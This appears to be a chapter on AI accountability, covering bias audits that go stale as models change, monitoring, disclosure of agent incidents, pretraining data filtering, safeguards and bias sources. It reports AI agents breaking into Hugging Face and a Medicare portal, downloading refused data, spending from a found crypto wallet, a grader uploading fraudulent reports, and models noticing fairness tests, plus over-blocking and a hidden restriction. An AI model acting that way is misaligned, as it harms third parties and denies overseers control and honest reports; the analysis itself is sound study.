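The DeepSeek result comes from the larger study in which Facchini had models evaluate the same pitch from different founders. Each time, the model decided whether to invest and gave an amount in euros. The 216 founder profiles combined two genders, six origins, three names for each gender and origin, two levels of university and three countries. Each model evaluated every profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

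Facchini ran four models on 14 September 2025 and six on the same date in 2026. Five weeks later, six models judged six different pitches each. The three runs took 21,600, 32,400 and 194,400 calls, a total of 248,400 over 13 months, to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. The table shows what happened to the first four models. The "elite gap" is the average amount for founders from elite universities minus the average for the others, counting a refusal as zero.

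| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Its elite gap in 2025 | Successor's elite gap in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available a year later, with a shutdown set for January 2027 | €16,950 | €24,987 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host, Together AI, withdrew it from the access route used in the audit on 14 May 2026 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
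| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Every model favoured elite founders in every run on the original pitch. Across the six pitches, the advantage was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini suggests that the models learned the preference from similar data, which reflect investors' past behaviour. A fund might defend the preference by arguing that a Harvard degree is relevant evidence about a founder. Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair, and examines only how long a measurement of it remains accurate.

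The bias stayed in the same direction but changed in size and form. GPT-4.1's elite gap shrank from €16,950 to €12,966, although the model's name stayed the same. A preference for founders with French names over those with white American names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). However, there were only 36 founder names, and no individual change is statistically significant once the analysis allows for differences between names and for the number of tests.

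Providers can make an audit out of date by changing how they serve a model, such as by adjusting its safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and that this can alter what the same model produces. Providers can also replace the model, sometimes while customers go on using the old name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, but the model's responses don't indicate the change.

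If the provider replaces a model, the old audit describes a different product and the deployer has to start again. If the provider only changes how it serves the model, repeating part of the audit may be enough to show whether the results have changed. A deployer often can't tell which has happened, or whether anything has. Facchini could not determine which explained the new results from GPT-4.1, partly because the 2025 responses included no record of the model that produced them.

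Notice periods before a model is retired offer limited help. OpenAI and Mistral say they give six months' notice for generally available models, Anthropic 60 days, and Together AI two to three weeks. Google states no minimum for stable versions. Facchini could compare the stated period with the actual one in two cases, and in these OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay stable. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, by which time the tool may be running on a different model.

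Facchini advises deployers to use a fixed version where they can, record which model answered each request, and repeat the audit when the provider announces a retirement or a redirect. They should test both the decision and the amount, and keep the exact prompt so they can repeat the test. Facchini also wants regulators to require providers to announce changes and identify the model version in every response. This division of work seems right, because the provider already knows when it changes a model, while each customer would have to run thousands of calls to find out.

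The study is limited to one simulated task. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, it compares an old model in 2025 with a new one in 2026, so some of the difference may be due to the year that passed. Facchini also repeated each run only once. The elite gap of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same, and two runs are too few to tell whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation.

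### Monitoring and feedback loops

Some failures appear only once people use the system. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to study users' responses, identify when a model did something wrong, and diagnose the fault. Replaying old conversations with a new model takes fewer resources and can be used to look for faults before release, but OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not trigger the failures that occur in current private use.

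Users' reactions reveal only the problems that users notice. People will complain if their code does not run, but they may not complain about flattery they enjoy, and a rejected applicant never sees the summary that left out one of their jobs. The retailer has to look for errors like that itself, perhaps by comparing 100 summaries a month with the original CVs.

When a company builds a product on a hosted model, it and the model's provider each have only part of the information needed to respond to misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, explains the alerts it sends when it detects possible misbehaviour. An alert may include a category of concern, but it does not include a transcript. It may also report that OpenAI has paused a request, though the work may have continued and earlier actions may not have been reversed. The deployer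 has to find the affected task and repair the damage, which it may be unable to do if it keeps no records of its own.

What a system produces can also end up in its next training set, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose the software firm collects the summaries that recruiters have approved and uses them to train next year's assistant. Let r be the share of summaries that omit a job, c the share of those omissions that recruiters catch and correct, and k the factor by which training makes the remaining habit stronger or weaker. Then:

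next year's r = r × k × (1 − c)

Suppose the omission rate r starts at 12.5 per cent and k is 1.5 because the reward still favours short summaries. If recruiters catch half the omissions, the rate falls to about 9.4 per cent after one year and 7 per cent after two. If they catch only a tenth, it rises to about 16.9 per cent and then 22.8 per cent. The real process is messier, but the example shows why weak review does more damage once its results become training data, since each approved mistake then counts as an example of good work. The firm can weaken the loop by labelling machine-written summaries and training partly on new summaries written by people who have read only the CV.

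A feedback loop can also form during training when another model does the grading. A grader that misses a cheat may still reward it, which makes the cheat more likely next time. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an essay in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that OpenAI's agents had probably been rewarded for cheating.

### Who must detect, tell and repair

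Bengio was writing about an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The attack went on for days, and OpenAI noticed it only well after the threat was over, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI later set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents. By mid-October it listed 19, Forlini reports. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

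In one case, an agent doing research downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused its request. In another, a model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to make a payment during a test on 26 June. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. In both cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the action might be unethical or unauthorised, then went ahead. A program that searched the reasoning for such doubts could have alerted someone the same day.

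Outsiders have sometimes been quicker to report problems than the developer. On 3 August the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the limits of a cyber-security test that had begun nine days earlier. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks that agents were targeting the wiki.

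Eleven days after that acknowledgement, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose such behaviour, along with six reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) notes that the framework also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which incidents to include. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an outside catalogue, notes that public material on an incident often contains very little information, which makes its severity hard to judge.

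The breach of an Australian government website shows which steps take time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and texts released to parliament. The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

- 19 June: An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of a public model, is researching medical spending. It breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
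- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past training and test runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public.
- 11 September: Staff at Services Australia find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: The agency confirms that the weakness is real.

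The office of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and national cyber-security officials heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI's own review found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Albanese still said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

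The dates support him. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency. Detection was OpenAI's job because it had sent the agent onto the internet and had the agent's logs. Searching billions of old runs is slow, which excuses some of the 54 days, but OpenAI could have monitored the agent while it was running. The 29 days are harder to excuse. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and anyone else could have found it too. Only Services Australia could fix the flaw, and it could not start until it knew the flaw existed.

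OpenAI did not need to finish its investigation before it sent a warning. It should also have made sure that someone had read the warning, because an inbox for public tips is a poor place for a company to report that its software has broken into a government server. The Australian side bears less responsibility. Services Australia was responsible for the weakness in its portal, and a day and a half is slow for an urgent message, but nothing about the address showed that the message was urgent. The government was responsible for the further delay in reaching the prime minister's office.

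Services Australia had to fix the portal, and OpenAI had to deal with its model's behaviour. Forlini reports that the company has tightened its security, cut off live internet access during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. Grading needed improvement because the automated grader in the hospital-bed case had marked some of the agent's answers correct. But OpenAI cannot leave the checking to another model. In the most recent case on its list, from 6 October, the model that misbehaved was itself a grader, and it had tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Someone at the company has to read a sample of the graders' verdicts alongside the original runs.

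## Designing out consequences that can be named in advance

The Medicare breach showed that a company can take months to find harm its system has done and tell the people affected. Preventing harm is usually better, and a company can plan to do so if somebody names the harm before the system is in use. The common claim that developers can design out the consequences they intend or foresee relies on this, but it combines three situations that need different remedies.

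### Who wants the effect

A developer can sometimes prevent a consequence that can be named in advance. Suppose a retailer asks a software firm for a score that marks down job applicants who seem likely to join a trade union. The firm can prevent this deliberate penalty by refusing the order, because its engineers would have to build it. A model trained on old ratings might still mark such applicants down without anyone intending it.

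In other cases a user wants the effect. Someone may ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, or ask an image generator to undress a colleague. The developer can only make the aim harder to achieve, and the person may try again with different words or another company's model.

Everyone in charge also expects some side effects that nobody wants, such as the skin-cancer detector's six wrong classifications in every hundred. The developer can reduce the number of errors or have a doctor look at the doubtful images, but eliminating every error might mean giving up the product.

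In all three situations, somebody can describe the effect in advance. The head of testing can then turn that description into a test with a pass mark, and the company can make one person responsible for the result. A requirement like "the summary must not mention union membership" is easy to test, but "the summary must be fair" is hard to test until somebody decides what would count as unfair.

### What a company can do at each stage

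| Stage | Means of prevention | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before data collection | Decline to build the system or feature | Its benefits and income | A competitor may build it |
| Dataset assembly | Leave out data that teach a dangerous skill | Some useful knowledge | Users can supply the missing information or train the model further |
| Training | Teach the model to refuse | Refusals of harmless requests | Unusual requests may get through, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model |
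| Release | Block certain requests, or admit only vetted users | Honest users have to prove who they are or go without | A vetted user may still cause harm |
| Deployment | Limit the files, accounts and websites the system can reach | The system completes fewer tasks | Harm through whatever access remains |
| Release and deployment | Forbid certain uses by contract | Legal work, checks and some lost customers | The ban has little effect unless somebody detects a breach |

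Limiting access, as the gym's booking software could have done, has the advantage of not relying on the model's judgement. A contract is a weaker safeguard, because the software firm may never learn that a retailer has broken the licence by using the CV assistant to choose whom to make redundant.

Vetting users has a different weakness, because knowing who somebody is may reveal little about what they intend. Anthropic offers *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its strongest model for cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations that pass its checks. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in Anthropic's published case studies were working scientists, and it could not tell whether they meant any harm.

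### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can keep a model from acquiring that knowledge. Preventing this would be especially useful for models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot screen what people ask their own copies.

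The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text. For the others, they removed documents about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. They used another language model to extract a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers that experts had selected.

The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms. It removed about 8 per cent of the documents for the main part of pretraining and 9 per cent of those for a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase and let nearly half of them through. Even the most compute-intensive set-up, which used the classifier throughout, needed only 0.83 per cent as much computing as the training itself.

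The word list was crude and included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In one test, it caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with an existing set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that are closely related to the dangerous ones. They had to fix the test first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, when random guessing should score 25. They discarded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

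| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dual-use biology, options rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the options rated separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown together, they still scored nine or ten points above chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The filters had little effect on average general ability, and differences of a point or two may be due to luck. But these averages don't measure how much less useful the models would be to a vaccine researcher.

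The researchers then tried to undo the effects of filtering by training the models further on the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a deployer could remove it by accident. Training on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

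The filtered models could still use information in a prompt, and they answered well when the researchers supplied a paper's abstract along with a question about it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination of methods withstood further training combined with information in the prompt. Adding false biology documents to the training data gave no clear benefit and sometimes raised the models' scores.

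Filtering may not work for every effect a developer can name. Two other research groups had removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents. A model doesn't need such facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request.

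### What later studies found

Three hundred million tokens is not much text for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede this but argue that suitable text would be hard to get, since the dataset and tests they borrowed cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had the text could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing. If so, most of the protection would come from how hard the text is to obtain.

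Maiwald and colleagues left all viral proteins out of the training data for protein sequence models, which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. This reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but hardly affected performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance for under $80 even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. That was three to six times what it cost for a model about a fifth of the size, so the expense might become an obstacle for much larger models.

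More precise filtering seems to help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one thirtieth of the computation. Both effects grew with model size.

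Rathi and Radford also taught the models to refuse health questions. The model trained without the medical documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The model trained with tokens removed instead did not have this problem, and it refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. A developer therefore has to test how a filter affects later training as well as what it removes.

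Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical text from the pretraining data and, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of further training to match an unfiltered model on medical articles, compared with 0.10 million, roughly the length of a novel, after filtering alone. The extra step had little effect on the model's performance on general text, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology.

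A novel's worth of text is far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The two results are compatible, because one study measured how well small models predict medical articles and the other how well larger models answer difficult questions. Together they show that a claim of tamper resistance means little until the developer says what would count as recovery.

Filtering training data may not remove some harmful skills without also removing useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It also notes that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out. A deployer needs that figure, along with the subjects removed and the test results, to judge what the model can safely do.

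### The same requests to four chatbots

Users of consumer products have tried to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, a consequence that is easy to name in advance. After the social media company X announced new curbs on the public output of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, nine reporters tested it for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave Grok photographs of fully clothed people and said the subjects had not consented.

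Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests, according to TechStory's summary. In 17 of those cases, a reporter had said the purpose was to degrade the person. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that a later round produced 29 such images from 43 requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request.

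Three large companies had therefore designed out the effect, at least for people who ask openly. xAI had set itself a harder task because it also offered adult subscribers a mode for sensual images, so it had to separate permitted pictures from forbidden ones. That difficulty is a poor excuse here, because the reporters had told Grok that these pictures were forbidden.

People can still get the pictures from a model that refuses direct requests for them. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that security researchers later obtained graphic images from both ChatGPT and Grok with a prompt that did not directly ask for them. A company has to keep testing this kind of safeguard for as long as the product is on sale.

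### Blocking the wrong people

A safeguard can also block too much. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier screened each request and passed anything suspicious to a less capable model. This blocked Fable from answering almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected to frustrate legitimate users, but believed Fable could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, which a few users might want to do.

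Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards would intervene in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). A low average across all users doesn't help a biologist whose questions nearly all go to the weaker model.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million questions, it flags:

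dangerous questions = 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless questions = 999,900 × 0.05 = about 50,000

That is about 505 harmless questions for every dangerous one. If engineers cut the false alarms by 85 per cent without missing any more dangerous questions, about 76 would remain for every dangerous one. Accepting that many false alarms may be reasonable to prevent an epidemic, but it would be absurd to prevent rude poems.

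In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Patients can now get more help with laboratory results, and doctors with clinical work. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic's alternative to releasing Fable with broad blocking was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. The release was defensible, since people in other fields could use Fable and most biologists still got an answer from the weaker model.

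Fable's other safeguards had similar drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a stricter cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also restricted help with developing advanced AI models without making the restriction visible to users, and later apologised and changed this. While the restriction was hidden, users who did not know about it could not object when it was applied wrongly.

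Blocking can hinder outside testing too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some of their questions or passed them to the weaker model. Anthropic could reduce this problem by giving trusted evaluators a version with fewer restrictions.

### Why a named effect may survive

The common claim that consequences can be designed out if they can be named in advance is right about harm the developer itself wants, because the developer can stop working towards it. The claim is less reliable for harm a user wants and for foreseen side effects, even those the company has assigned someone to prevent.

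One reason is that the description may be incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues avoided deciding which biology is too dangerous by adopting an existing test, but a company with customers has to decide this itself and will leave some cases unclear. The same can happen in an ordinary product. If the software firm forbids its assistant to mention union membership, a summary could still say that the applicant "organised colleagues at the depot", and a hostile manager would take this to mean union activity.

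Another company that deploys a filtered model may also undo much of the safeguard by connecting the model to a library of virology papers, perhaps for a good medical reason. The developer should warn deployers about this, but the deployer chooses the library and should answer for that choice. A developer that hosts its own model has more control, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could open such a library only to trusted users.

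The hardest effects to design out are those the business depends on. Suppose a video app earns money for every minute people watch, and its engineers know that the recommendations keep some teenagers awake past midnight. They can measure this easily, and in about a week they could build a switch that stops recommendations at midnight. But if 8 per cent of viewing happens after midnight, the switch could cost the company up to 8 per cent of its advertising income.

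Nobody at the video app company wants tired teenagers, but the company wants minutes of viewing, and the minutes after midnight count towards the total. The side effect will continue until the company accepts fewer minutes, which a head of testing cannot decide alone. Responsibility for the midnight switch belongs to the chief executive or the board, who can decide to earn less. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a milder example of this conflict, since removing the flattery meant giving up some of the users' approval.

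## Why bias is harder to control

The engineers at the video app can measure late-night viewing, and they know which switch would stop it. A team that finds bias in its model often knows only that results differ between groups, and the obvious fix may not work. In Suresh and Guttag's example, adding more pictures of women improved a smile detector, but adding more ratings of women did not improve a hiring model.

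A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose recruiters rate candidates out of 100 and give women 5 points less, on average, than equally good men. Individual ratings also vary at random by about 10 points. If the engineer averages n ratings of equally good women, the result differs from their true merit by roughly:

error = −5 ± 10/√n

The random error is about 1 point with 100 ratings and 0.1 with 10,000. The 5-point bias stays the same however many ratings he collects, so he ends up with a very precise estimate of what prejudiced recruiters think. The smile detector's pictures, by contrast, were labeled correctly, but there were too few of them.

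### Where bias enters

The first version of this framework, from 2019, listed six sources of harm. The published version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), adds learning bias and replaces the example of a smile detector with one of a model that misses heart attacks in women.

| Source | Where it enters | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world, before anyone collects data | Women ran 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an accurate image search for "CEO" would show mostly men | Deliberately including more of some groups |
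| Representation bias | Data collection | About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, came from the United States and 2.1 per cent from India. Models trained on it were worse at recognising Indian bridegrooms | More examples from the missing groups |
| Measurement bias | Data collection and dataset assembly | Arrests stand in for crime, but police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily | A better label, or better measurement |
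| Aggregation bias | Training | A general language tool misreads posts by young people in Chicago gangs, some of which quote a local rapper | A model that allows for differences between groups |
| Learning bias | Training | Engineers shrink a model to save memory, and it gets worse at rare cases | A different training objective |
| Evaluation bias | Testing | Face benchmarks contained few darker-skinned women, so they hid the errors that *Gender Shades* found | Results for each group, and better test data |
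| Deployment bias | Deployment | Courts use a score that predicts reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence | Changing how people use the score |

Suresh and Guttag do not offer a checklist of remedies, because no list would suit every application, but their analysis still helps rule remedies out. Collecting more data helps only if the labels are sound, and changing the labels does nothing for a group that is missing from the data.

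One system can have several of these problems, and one can hide another. When the researcher in the new example added records of women who had had heart attacks, her model's results for women improved. But the records contain diagnoses, which are a proxy for disease, and doctors misdiagnose some groups more often than others. If doctors had overlooked heart attacks in some women, the records would list those women as healthy, and a model that also overlooked the heart attacks would be scored as correct.

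Historical bias differs from other kinds of bias because the data may be accurate. Google changed its image search to show more women among the results for "CEO". Whether it should have done so depends on what the search is for, and a product director is better placed to decide that than an engineer.

### When spending stood in for need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, including the software's inputs, its scores and the patients'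 later health.

The software's developer used medical spending as the label. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile. At the threshold for automatic places, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The software predicted spending well. Among patients with a middling score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest difficulties with transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Whatever the causes, an accurate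 forecast of spending underestimated how ill Black patients were.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatic places going to Black patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital does not know in advance. For a more practical comparison, the researchers trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

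| Label | Black patients | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could have defended any of these labels, yet the last nearly doubled the share of Black patients compared with the first. The model trained on it was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, which was the programme's purpose.

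Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with spending cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, with the inputs and training method unchanged.

This bias was unusually easy to repair. Hospitals already recorded illnesses, so a better label was available, and one company could change it for every customer. The researchers could also see inputs, scores and outcomes together, which outsiders rarely can. The engineer with the hiring model has none of these advantages, because no record exists of how well the rejected candidates would have performed.

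The manufacturer had followed ordinary practice. An actuaries' review of the ten most widely used products of this type also judged them by how well they predicted costs. That makes the original choice easier to excuse, but a developer who uses spending as a proxy for need today should expect the same bias. Whoever chooses the label is responsible for checking for it. The check is a simple comparison of how ill patients in each group are at the same score.

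The doctors in the programme corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

The choice of inputs also matters, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explores with the same case. Suppose a developer adds each patient's distance from the hospital. People who live far away go less often and cost less, so the new input improves the forecast of spending. A team that looks only at accuracy on the chosen label would therefore count it as progress. But these patients are no healthier, and the new input pushes them further down the list for help.

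### What audits of language models find

Researchers usually test employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this test to 14 language models. The study created 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real American job advertisements, giving one candidate in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. It then asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a telephone interview.

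OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. An earlier experiment with human recruiters at 108 large companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models with results for sex favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

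Gao and colleagues think developers' post-training first pushed the models past neutrality and has since brought some of them back. OpenAI's small models fit this account, since GPT-4o mini favoured Black names in 2024 and GPT-5.4 mini showed no gap in 2026. But only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the trend's starting point is uncertain. Gao and colleagues also did not examine how any of the models were trained.

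A more recent audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less evidence of bias. It sent about 40,000 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons.

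In hiring, applicants with Black names scored about 0.05 higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Gao and colleagues' study also found a difference in this direction, but the one here could be due to chance. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about a point in the earlier study, so newer models may not fully explain the different results. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 invented profiles for each kind of decision, and they could not rule out a modest penalty when the models ranked borrowers or patients.

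Their most useful findings are about auditing. When the four candidates differed only in their names, or only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models rated them as tied every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually called it a test of fairness. A head of testing who ran only this obvious test would learn nothing about how the model ranks real applicants, who are never identical. When the researchers disguised the name comparison by using candidates of different quality, the models mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2 per cent of the time.

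Being listed first also raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place in the rankings, roughly twice the largest effect of race, although the data are not sufficient to be certain which effect is bigger. If a retailer lists applicants alphabetically, this effect can disadvantage people from countries where surnames tend to begin with late letters, even though it is not racial bias in itself. The retailer can prevent this by shuffling the list.

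Audits can also raise false alarms. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks, applications with Black names seemed to score about a third of a point lower. The researchers then noticed that those names had ended up on weaker applications, and the difference almost vanished once they corrected this.

### Bias that a direct question misses

A model can reject a stereotype when someone asks about it and still follow the stereotype in other tasks. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with GPT-4, which did well on standard tests. For example, it answered that it lacked enough information on 98 per cent of questions designed to tempt it into a stereotyped guess. They then gave it and seven other models a task adapted from psychology. The model gets a list of words and must write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben,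 after each. The score is:

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype of women) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype of men) − 1

A score of 0 means no pattern and 1 means complete agreement with the stereotype. In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the subjects assigned to "girl" were arts or humanities and five of those assigned to "boy" were sciences, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When asked to sort pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives a score of 1.

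Part of that last result may come from the everyday use of "black" and "dark" to describe gloomy things. The effect was weaker with African and Arab names, and absent with Asian and Hispanic ones. But the models also made stereotyped decisions. After writing short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, GPT-4 more often suggested the secretary's job for the Black candidate and the executive's job for the White one.

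Those models are now old. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on ten models, run in mid-2025 with medical examples. All ten showed the pattern, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for social class. A model that reasons before it answers did not do significantly better than an ordinary one. The word associations also predicted the models' choices, for instance when they had to decide which of two patients was "adherent" and which "resistant".

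These tests force a choice that a sensible person would refuse to make, and when Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models chose them. Still, a model with no leaning would split its forced choices about evenly, so a steady preference suggests that the model has one. Such a leaning matters most in products that write freely about people. The software firm could have its CV assistant summarise the same 200 CVs under different names, then count how often the summaries describe each group as "confident" or "supportive". Asking the assistant whether women can lead would miss this kind of bias.

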